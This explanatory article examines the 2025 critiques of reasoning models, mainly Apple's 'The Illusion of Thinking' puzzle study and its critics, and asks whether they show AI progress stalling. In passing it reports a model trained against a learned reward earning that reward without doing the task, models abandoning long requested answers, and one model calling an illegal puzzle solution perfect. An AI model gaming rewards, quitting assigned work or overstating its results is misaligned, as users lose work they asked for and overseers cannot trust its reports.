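# The 2025 academic critiques of reasoning models and their use as evidence that AI progress had stalled

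## Reasoning models and what a plateau claim asserts

In 2025 several research groups published papers on the weaknesses of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The best known, *The Illusion of Thinking* from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), reported that accuracy on puzzles fell to about zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Commentators cited the papers as evidence that AI had reached a plateau. Critics replied that some of the failures came from the tests. To judge that dispute, a reader needs to know roughly how these models work and what a plateau claim asserts.

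### From a prompting trick to a training method

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An ordinary chat model starts its answer with the first token it writes. This works for a question like the capital of France, but it is a handicap on a competition problem, because each new token depends on the text so far, and that text contains no intermediate results. In 2022 researchers found that when they added a phrase such as "think step by step" to the prompt, models wrote out steps and did better on hard questions. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes the first reasoning models as a specialised extension of that technique.

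Reasoning models write out their working because of their training, so it no longer depends on the prompt. OpenAI's post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, the first widely used model of this kind. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning in training and, separately, with more computation spent on each answer.

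The steps a reasoning model writes out before its final answer are called the *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*. Researchers count the tokens in it, called *thinking tokens*, as a rough measure of effort.

Most of the training relies on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes a response. A program compares the final answer with the known one and pays a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that rewarded responses become more likely. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training maximises the average of

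$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The KL term measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has drifted from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The formula includes no score for the intermediate reasoning, so a trace can take any form as long as it ends in a correct answer.

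In *Tulu 3* the gains were small: on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%. The Chinese company DeepSeek got far more out of a similar idea. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published that January, describes an experimental model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a *base model*, the language model as it stands before such training. For each question R1-Zero wrote sixteen responses, and the algorithm scored each one against the rest of its group:

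$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$. A correct answer among fifteen wrong ones is strongly reinforced. If all sixteen are wrong, the correctness reward does not distinguish between them. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer, although no part of the reward was for length.

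For example, DeepSeek published a trace in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and reaches $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. Some lines later it interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. DeepSeek presents this as a sign of spontaneous self-correction. The printed algebra before the interruption is correct, so the excerpt is better evidence that the model had acquired the habit of rechecking its work than that it had caught a mistake.

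### The output limit, and the models the critics tested

Every model has an *output limit*, the largest number of tokens it may produce in one response. For a reasoning model, the limit covers both the trace and the answer. Such a limit can also constrain a model during training. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the cap, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that step.

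Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, shows how reasoning can reduce the space left for an answer. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presents it as both an ordinary model and a reasoning model, since users can turn extended reasoning on or off and set a token budget for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, that budget counts toward the maximum response length, which is strictly enforced. Willison reports that the model could write up to 64,000 tokens in thinking mode, or 128,000 with a special setting. If the limit is 64,000 and the reasoning uses 60,000, only 4,000 tokens remain for the answer, and the model will fail any task whose correct answer is longer than that, however good its reasoning was.

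DeepSeek-R1 (the finished model that followed R1-Zero) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear in most of the critiques, partly because users could read their reasoning traces. OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a summary written by the model, so researchers who wanted to study the trace as well as the final answer had to use DeepSeek's or Anthropic's models. Both models also have a natural comparison, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a standard mode and DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3. All of these are early systems by now, and OpenAI lists o1 as deprecated.

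### Contamination

A test score is evidence of a model's ability only if the model has not been exposed to the test before. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Developers train on much of the public web, so any exam with published answers is at risk. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) also counts choosing between versions of a model by their scores on a benchmark, because this fits the model to the benchmark even if none of its problems were in the training data.

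*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for memorization by cutting problems off partway through and letting models continue the text. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which concerns perfect powers and $2^{24}$, word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. The larger test used MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, with the last 40% of each problem removed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the missing text exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a problem set released in 2025, Qwen's exact completions fell to zero and its correct answers to 2%.

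Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on arithmetic problems newly generated by a program, and found that correct rewards improved performance reliably but random rewards did not. They attribute the earlier gains to random rewards helping the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

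Scores on the 2024 AIME, the exam behind the best-known results for both o1 and R1-Zero, may also be inflated. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than that comparison predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. Lowering scores by that much would shrink the reported rise from 12% to 74% but still leave a substantial gain.

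Some researchers who wanted clean tests generated their problems with a program. A program can produce puzzles or sums that nobody has posted anywhere and make each one slightly harder than the last, which no exam allows. Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles for this reason. Others kept their problems secret. For FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned several hundred new problems from mathematicians and published only a handful. *Soohak* (2026), itself a mathematics benchmark, notes that secrecy reduces transparency and reproducibility. Outsiders cannot check the results and must trust whoever holds the problems. *First Proof* (2026) notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to a subset of its problems and solutions. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), Epoch AI and OpenAI answered critics by saying that a verbal agreement ruled out training on this material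 and that a withheld subset existed for unbiased testing.

Balunovic and colleagues take a third approach, testing models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event. Even then, they found that 8 of the 2025 AIME problems closely resembled problems online.

The most drastic option is to use problems that nobody has solved, so that a model has no solution to copy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and it requires proofs that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom still treat contamination as a matter of degree, because a new proof may only lightly rearrange published techniques, and experts can take a long time to tell whether it does.

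Contamination raises scores, so it cannot explain a failure. It matters to the critiques because a model that does well on old exams and badly on new puzzles may have partly memorized the exam answers. But new puzzles can also have flaws that lower scores.

### Four claims

People who say that AI has hit a wall may mean any of several things. Four claims in particular tend to run together:

- **(a)** This model failed this task.
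- **(b)** It failed because it cannot reason, and not because of something in the test.
- **(c)** The training method has a limit that more of the same training will not remove.
- **(d)** Progress in AI has stopped or soon will.

A properly run experiment is enough to establish (a). Establishing (b) requires ruling out every other cause of the failure, which is hard. For example, a model with a 64,000-token output limit will fail to print every whole number from 1 to 100,000 because the answer needs at least 100,000 tokens. That failure doesn't show that the model cannot count. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to the Apple paper, argues more generally that an evaluation has to be able to "distinguish reasoning from typing". Whether this complaint is fair to Apple's puzzles depends on how long the answers were and what the models did on shorter ones.

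Even if (b) holds for some model, it may reflect that particular model rather than the way such models are trained. DeepSeek reported that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, and explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking code takes a long time. More of the same training might well remove that weakness. To support (c), a researcher has to vary the amount of training and show that the gains stop, or else show that the method cannot supply something the task needs. The main attempt to do this is the study that compared reasoning models with their base models by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

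DeepSeek concedes that the training method needs a reliable checker, which doesn't exist for tasks such as good writing. If another model assigns the reward instead, the model in training tends to find ways to earn it without doing the task. This limits where the method applies, but it doesn't imply a ceiling in mathematics or programming, where checkers exist. DeepSeek expects machines to surpass people in those fields, though this forecast is worth discounting because it comes from a developer.

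Unlike the other claims, (d) is about change over time. Suppose the best model available today scores 20 out of 100 on some test. If the best models of the two previous years scored 5 and 10, performance is doubling every year, but if both scored 20, progress on the test has stopped. Today's result is the same in both cases, so it establishes (a) but cannot settle (d) on its own.

For the Erdős benchmark, for example, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. These scores alone are equally consistent with a field that has stalled and one that has just begun to solve such problems. They will be evidence about (d) once somebody runs later models on the same problems with the same budget.

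Balunovic and colleagues have something closer to a time series, because although they ran their tests in 2025, they included models released at different times. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, a university-run mathematics competition, models released before September 2024 scored under 10%, the first reasoning models did much better, and GPT-5 reached 88.3%. GPT-5 came out after the competition, so its developer could in principle have trained on the problems. Even so, anyone who had looked only at the models available in August 2024 would have seen low scores and no sign of the improvement that followed.

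Someone can infer (d) from (c) only by adding two assumptions. The first is that the limit is close to what models can already do, since a distant limit would not stop progress for years. The second is that no other method will take over when this one reaches its limit.

The second part is easy to assume without noticing. If someone had proved in August 2024 that larger pretraining runs, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, would bring no further gains, claim (c) would have been true of pretraining. Claim (d) would still have been false within weeks, because o1 improved by a different route, whose constraints, OpenAI wrote, "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". Reasoning models could also reach a limit and be overtaken in the same way. Some possible routes were already visible in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator while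 it worked, and DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version.

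## Apple's puzzle study: design and reported results

Before they turned to puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning and standard models on ordinary mathematics tests. They paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode against the same model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, giving both sides of each pair the same total number of tokens. Standard models write shorter answers, so they got more attempts, which could only help them because the score was pass@k. On MATH-500, the reasoning models scored about the same as the standard ones. They scored slightly higher on the 2024 AIME and had a wider lead on the 2025 AIME.

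That growing lead has two possible explanations. The newer exam may be harder, so long reasoning helps more, or the models may have seen less of it in training, so the standard models could no longer rely on memory. Human results suggested some contamination of the 2024 exam, as they did for Balunovic and colleagues, but Apple's researchers could not separate the two effects using the exams. They wanted problems whose difficulty they could set themselves.

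### The four puzzles

They chose four puzzles with short rules and a size, N, that they could raise one step at a time.

In *Tower of Hanoi*, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg. The solver moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a peg, and never puts a disk on a smaller one. The largest disk cannot reach the third peg until the other N − 1 disks are on the middle one, and afterwards those N − 1 disks have to go on top of it. If $M(N)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

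$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which works out to $2^N - 1$. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twelve take 4,095.

*Checker Jumping* uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide into the empty square next to it or jump into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backwards. Each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 squares, for a total of $2N(N+1)$. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes $N^2$ jumps of two squares each. The remaining 2N squares take one slide each. Every solution therefore has exactly $N^2 + 2N$ moves, which equals $(N+1)^2 - 1$, or 24 for four checkers a side. The puzzle is difficult because a bad move can't be reversed and may lead to a dead end.

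In *River Crossing*, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Two pairs need 5 crossings and three pairs need 11.

*Blocks World* starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty third space. The solver can only move the top block of a stack, and has to combine the blocks into one stack where the first stack stood. The blocks in the new stack must alternate between the two original stacks. With four blocks, B starts on A and D starts on C, and the goal is a single stack of D, B, C, A from the bottom up. The new bottom block comes from the second stack, so the solver has to move every block in the first stack away and then back.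 The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

These puzzles only partly avoid contamination. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students, and the Apple researchers write in a later revision that models have probably seen standard programs for solving such puzzles. A firmer advantage is that a program can check every move, including those a model tries in the middle of its reasoning.

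### Models, prompts and scoring

Most of the puzzle experiments used the two pairs of models from the mathematics comparison. For the accuracy and token-count comparisons, Apple's researchers added o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at its medium and high effort settings, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response, and no model could run code. The researchers left the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, at 1.0.

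Every prompt gave the rules and a worked example and asked for a list of moves in a fixed format. For Tower of Hanoi, each entry named a disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to. The prompt also told the model to write out every move whenever it considered a possible solution in its reasoning trace, which let the study's software find candidate solutions there. This instruction also lengthened the output for long puzzles, because a model that follows it writes its solution at least twice, once in the trace and once in the answer.

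The worked example for Tower of Hanoi is a full solution for three disks, and the one for River Crossing is a full solution for two pairs, so a model could solve puzzles of those sizes by copying the example.

A simulator played through each answer move by move. For Tower of Hanoi, it checked that both pegs existed, that the disk was on top of the peg the model took it from, and that it did not land on a smaller disk. An answer was correct only if every move was legal and the final position matched the goal, but it did not have to be the shortest solution. The simulator also recorded where the first illegal move occurred.

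"The Illusion of Thinking" reports 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, excluding answers that ignored the requested format. This filter keeps a correct solution in odd notation from counting as a failure of reasoning, but it also means that the scores describe only the answers that passed it. With 25 answers, a model that solves a puzzle once in twenty tries would score zero more than a quarter of the time, so a zero shows only that the model solves the puzzle rarely or never. The number of answers cannot always have been 25, because the revised paper includes accuracies of 18.2% and 44.1%, and neither is possible with 25 answers.

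### Three ranges of difficulty, and the collapse

Shojaee and colleagues divide their results into three ranges of puzzle size. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and extra attempts did not help. The reasoning models failed at somewhat larger sizes than the standard models did.

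The abstract states the first of these findings more strongly, saying that standard models "surprisingly outperform" reasoning models on easy tasks. The more cautious wording in the results section is the better one to rely on.

*Accuracy collapse* is their name for the fall to about zero. The size at which it happens differs from model to model, but the paper gives these approximate points:

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves in a shortest solution |
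|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | about 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers a side | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | about 30 blocks | at least 45 |

The last entry is a lower bound because the rules require each of the 15 blocks in the first stack to move twice and each of the other 15 to move at least once.

Accuracy fell as solutions to a given puzzle grew longer, but solution length predicted very little about accuracy across different puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that need around 100 moves, while the same models failed at River Crossing puzzles that need 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs.

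*The Illusion of Thinking* considers whether River Crossing is simply a harder search. The puzzle does offer more choices at each step as it grows, but the paper points out that there are far fewer possible 11-move solutions than 255-move ones. It favours the explanation that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are probably rare on the web, so models would have had little chance to learn them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, a critique of the paper, similarly concludes that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty. But the explanation also weakens the paper's own argument. If success depends on what a model has practised, then the puzzle size at which it collapses depends partly on its training data, and is hard to interpret as a general limit on how far the model can reason.

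### Thinking tokens that rise and then fall

As the puzzles grew, reasoning models at first wrote longer traces. Near the point of collapse, the traces began to get shorter, although the puzzles were still getting harder and the models were, according to Shojaee and colleagues, well below the output limit. The researchers call this finding counterintuitive. They saw the pattern in most of the experiments with R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and they take it to suggest a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale their effort.

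The limit is an interpretation of the measured decline in tokens, because a token count shows that a model stopped early but not why. The model might have had no other approach to try, or training might have taught it to cut short a task whose answer looks too long to write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* leans toward the second explanation and treats Apple's results as evidence that models have some awareness of their own limits. Deciding between the two would require examining what the models wrote before they stopped.

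### What the traces contain

The researchers analyzed reasoning traces only from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. They extracted every candidate solution, ran each one through the simulator, and recorded how far into the trace it appeared.

On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call *overthinking*. On medium puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. Past the point where accuracy collapsed, the traces contained no correct solutions. In Tower of Hanoi, the first pattern held for one to three disks, the second for four to seven, and the third for eight or more. When the model failed, it often settled on a wrong answer early and used its remaining tokens without abandoning it.

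One step in the method exaggerates how much models strayed from the right answer on easy puzzles. When a trace contained the same list of moves more than once, Apple's researchers kept only the first copy. Suppose a model finds the right answer at once, writes it out five more times to be sure, and tries one wrong alternative near the end. The data then show one correct solution at the start and one wrong one at the end, without the five repetitions. The model did waste tokens, but it strayed less than the plot suggests.

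A trace reprinted in the paper shows this sort of repetition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks, which takes three moves, on its first try. By the authors' count, it then goes over the same solution six more times. Some of this repetition came from the prompt, where one line seems to show only disk 1 on the goal peg. The model quotes the line, raises the possibility that it is a typo, and returns to that possibility twice.

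Their other example, in which the same model attempts River Crossing with two pairs, is harder to excuse. The model rejects three legal positions because it misapplies the rule about agents, then accepts an illegal one. In the third move of its solution, actor 2 and agent 2 join actor 1 on the far bank while agent 1 is still on the near side, so actor 1 is with a rival agent and without his own. The model calls the solution perfect and submits it, even though the prompt included a correct solution to the same puzzle as the worked example. The failure has nothing to do with long answers, so this trace is better evidence that these models reason unreliably than a zero on a puzzle with a thousand moves, although it is only one trace, chosen to illustrate an error.

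### Handing over the algorithm

In a further experiment, Apple's researchers added a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi to the prompt and told the model it could use this as a scratchpad. The procedure was the recursive method behind the formula above, written as a short program in plain words: move the smaller disks aside, move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports a test in which the prompt gave models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers expected accuracy to improve, because carrying out a known procedure should take less work than finding and checking a solution. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The paper infers that the models' weakness lies partly in carrying out and checking steps, and would remain even if they always knew what to do. Critics dispute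 this inference, arguing that models already know the procedure and gain nothing from being given it again.

The researchers also saw evidence of unreliable execution in where the first error occurred. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, the first illegal move usually came around move 100. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4. Reasoning models got further on average than standard models, but their results also varied more, and on the largest puzzles the standard models sometimes got further.

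"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports that models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks after getting past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so the first hundred moves are the same in both, and a program that followed the procedure would do equally well on them. The paper concludes that models apply what they have learned inconsistently from one size to another. But random slips would also put the first error in different places, so the comparison doesn't show that the models used a different strategy for the larger puzzle.

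### The authors' conclusions and their limits

In its June version, "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that reasoning models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity. It adds that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" and describes the fall in thinking tokens as a sign of an inherent limit in how these models use computation.

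Those sentences go well beyond the observation that particular models failed particular puzzles. Most of the later dispute was about whether the researchers had ruled out other causes. The remark about barriers is a claim about the training method, and it needs the word "may" because the study tested only finished models. The researchers did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning a model had received or compare older reasoning models with their successors. If anything, their paired comparison suggests that the training method helped, because the reasoning models collapsed at larger puzzle sizes than the standard ones. The experiments cannot show how much further more training would push the collapse, and they did not test whether AI progress had stopped.

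The limitations section of "The Illusion of Thinking", which received much less attention than the title, acknowledges that the puzzles "represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not reflect the variety of real-world problems or those that need a lot of knowledge. For most experiments, the researchers had access to the models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not study what happens inside the models. They also note that a simulator can check a puzzle solution perfectly, step by step, which is not possible in less structured subjects.

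### The revisions and peer review

Shojaee and colleagues posted the first version on 7 June 2025 and labelled it a preprint, so the people who argued about it that month were arguing about a paper that had not yet appeared at a conference or in a journal. After the criticism the authors revised it and added an appendix that answers the main objections. The main changes were these:

- They removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, because of concerns that the answers would not fit within the models' limits.
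- They restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. Critics had pointed out that the larger puzzles have no solution with a three-person boat. The authors' own description is milder: at that size the puzzle calls for a boat that holds four, which changes its structure and makes it less suitable as a test of planning.
- They repeated the supplied-algorithm experiment on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar than Tower of Hanoi, and again saw no meaningful improvement. The procedure they supplied there is a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do the searching.
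- They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest next token, to find out whether random choices over a long answer had caused the collapse.

R1 also collapsed at temperature zero, which removes randomness from its output, and it did so on smaller puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, a size at which it had solved 18.2% of puzzles at the normal setting. The gap was much larger in Blocks World. Without randomness, R1 collapsed at four blocks, while at the normal setting it solved 44.1% of four-block puzzles and did not collapse until thirty blocks. The researchers conclude that randomness is not the main cause. They also defend their decision not to let models run code, saying that they wanted to study the reasoning and already knew the answers.

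None of this led Apple's researchers to withdraw a main finding. They argue that the collapse comes at sizes well below the ones they cut, at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi and three pairs in River Crossing. This reply is fair for the smaller puzzles, since the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves and most models still failed it. But it doesn't justify the zero scores on the larger River Crossing puzzles, which should never have counted against the models.

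The paper passed peer review, and Shojaee and colleagues published it in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The conference version also reports on a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Shojaee and colleagues softened some of the abstract's language for the conference version. The abstract on Apple's research page ends by raising "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". The conference abstract drops the word "crucial" and raises questions about the nature of the models' reasoning, which leaves more room for the possibility that the models do reason. Both versions have the same title and describe a "complete accuracy collapse" and three ranges of difficulty.

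## Why models fail at long Tower of Hanoi solutions

Tower of Hanoi is the best of Apple's four puzzles for finding out why models fail. Every size has a solution, a formula gives the exact number of moves, and a short rule produces each move, so a failure can't come from an impossible puzzle or a difficult search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight.

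Critics of Apple's paper gave three explanations. The answer may be too long for the output limit. The model may stop working through the moves because there are so many. Or it may get a small share of the moves wrong, which is enough to make a long solution fail. All three can be true of the same model at different puzzle sizes, and Apple's data can partly distinguish them.

### Whether the answer fits

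Someone who posts on X as @scaling01 reran Apple's Tower of Hanoi prompts soon after the paper came out and counted about ten tokens for each move. The blogger thezvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes the results. At ten tokens a move, the answers have these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
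| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With thirteen disks or more, the list of moves alone exceeds the 64,000-token limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so these models were certain to score zero however well they reasoned. With twelve disks, one copy of the list fits, but a model that followed Apple's prompt and also wrote the list in its trace would need 81,900 tokens. Apple's researchers cut the sizes above twelve from their revised paper but kept twelve.

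At eight disks, two copies of the move list take up only 8% of the output limit. The reasoning also needs tokens, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in a comment quoted by thezvi. After reserving enough tokens for one copy of the list, a model has about 240 left per move at eight disks, about 50 at ten and fewer than 6 at twelve. A model that wrote down every disk's position after each move could run short at ten disks but would have plenty of room at eight. The output limit explains the zeros from thirteen disks up and may contribute to those just below, but it doesn't explain a collapse that begins at seven to nine.

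Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, claimed that it did. (Opus is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and the reply, which also circulates as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke.) They assumed five tokens a move and an answer that repeats the whole list at every step, which gives

$$T(N) \approx 5\,(2^N-1)^2 + C$$

tokens for N disks, where C is a fixed overhead. From this they concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had room for seven or eight disks at most, which is just where Apple's researchers saw accuracy collapse.

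But Apple's answer format requires each move only once. Apple's results also contradict the formula, which gives 325,125 tokens for eight disks. That is about five times DeepSeek-R1's limit, yet DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. The arithmetic also contains a slip. By this formula, seven disks already take 80,645 tokens, so the largest puzzle that fits into 64,000 tokens has six disks.

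In a second version of the reply, Lawsen used ten tokens per move and conceded that the collapse comes well before the output limit. The original calculation appears only in an appendix of that version. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, an October 2025 study of the same puzzle, repeats that calculation's claim that the length of the answer grows roughly with the square of the number of moves.

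### Models that stop working through the moves

The output limit could still matter indirectly if models abandon long answers well before reaching it. People who read the models' responses found signs of this.

According to @scaling01, once a puzzle had more than about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the problem and the algorithm, then wrote out its answer without reasoning through the individual moves. In another rerun of Apple's puzzle, the same model's responses for nine or more disks stated that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and ended with a wrong list of moves in the requested format. Some models stopped partway through the list. Opus and Lawsen quote one such response from the @scaling01 rerun: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

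Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found something similar in DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, the model calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut but didn't find one. With fewer disks, it wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be, then worked through the moves.

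This gives a simple reason for the fall in thinking tokens that "The Illusion of Thinking" called counterintuitive. A model uses many tokens to reason through 127 moves but very few to respond that 1,023 is too many. In the @scaling01 rerun, token use peaked at around nine to eleven disks. Goedecke adds that the test changes at this point, from measuring whether a model can carry out a procedure to measuring whether it can find a way to produce the answer without carrying it out. A plot of accuracy against the number of disks combines these two measurements in a single curve.

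Apple's software scores such a response according to how it ends. If the response contains no list of moves, the format filter removes it from the sample. If the list breaks off partway, the answer fails without containing an illegal move. If the model writes a full list without working it out, the list probably does contain an illegal move. The early illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues report could therefore come from lists written without reasoning, but not from lists that merely stopped short.

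Commentators disagreed about what a refusal shows. Colin Fraser, whom thezvi quotes, argued that anything that can reliably carry out logical steps can solve Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't reliably carry out those steps. thezvi answered that a model's failure to do something in one test is weak evidence that it can't, and weaker still if the test gives it a reason to stop. In the same post, the economist Kevin Bryan said that developers train reasoning models to give an approximate answer or a heuristic when the full calculation would take too long. Fraser's argument has some force, because a user who needs the full list of moves is no better off with a model that won't write it than with one that can't. But the distinction matters for the claim that models have hit a fundamental barrier, since developers could presumably train models not to stop early by rewarding persistence.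 Goedecke expects this to work but doesn't report trying it.

The evidence for early stopping is a few people's descriptions of a few responses. They don't report how often it happened at each puzzle size, so readers can't tell how much of the collapse it explains. Early stopping also leaves some failures unexplained. DeepSeek-R1 failed about four in five eight-disk puzzles in Apple's tests, and Goedecke says the model stops trying at eight or nine disks.

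### Small errors over many moves

The third explanation needs no change in the model's behaviour at all. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes a puzzle with N disks with probability

$$P(N) = p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

If the model gets 99.5% of moves right, its chances are as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a correct list |
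|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Each additional disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares this imaginary model's chance of success, so 53% becomes 28% and 28% becomes 8%. Accuracy declines smoothly when plotted against the number of moves. It appears to drop suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, as Apple's researchers did, even though nothing special happens to the model at eight or nine disks.

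Small models trained on Tower of Hanoi can get almost every token right and still not solve the puzzle reliably. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of whether models can handle longer problems than those in their training, includes models trained on puzzles with up to eight disks. With twelve disks, one type of model still got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but how often it solved the whole puzzle depended on the random seed used in training. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles including Tower of Hanoi, also attributes the sharp collapse to local errors that compound as each extra disk doubles the length of the solution.

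Opus and Lawsen make a similar calculation for tokens. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right has less than a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000 in a row without a mistake. They reject this as proof that language models can't do long tasks, because it assumes that a model can't notice its limits and adapt. That objection is reasonable when a model is allowed to write a program or check its work. It is weaker for Apple's test, where the answer had to be a complete list of moves and one illegal move made it fail.

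### What the authors' replies rule out

Shojaee and colleagues' replies to their critics address different explanations. Removing the puzzles with more than twelve disks addresses only the output limit. The early first errors, at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, are good evidence that the model did not run out of room, but they are also what one would expect if errors accumulate. If a model gets 2% of moves wrong, its first mistake comes at about move 50 on average, whether the solution has 255 moves or 1,023.

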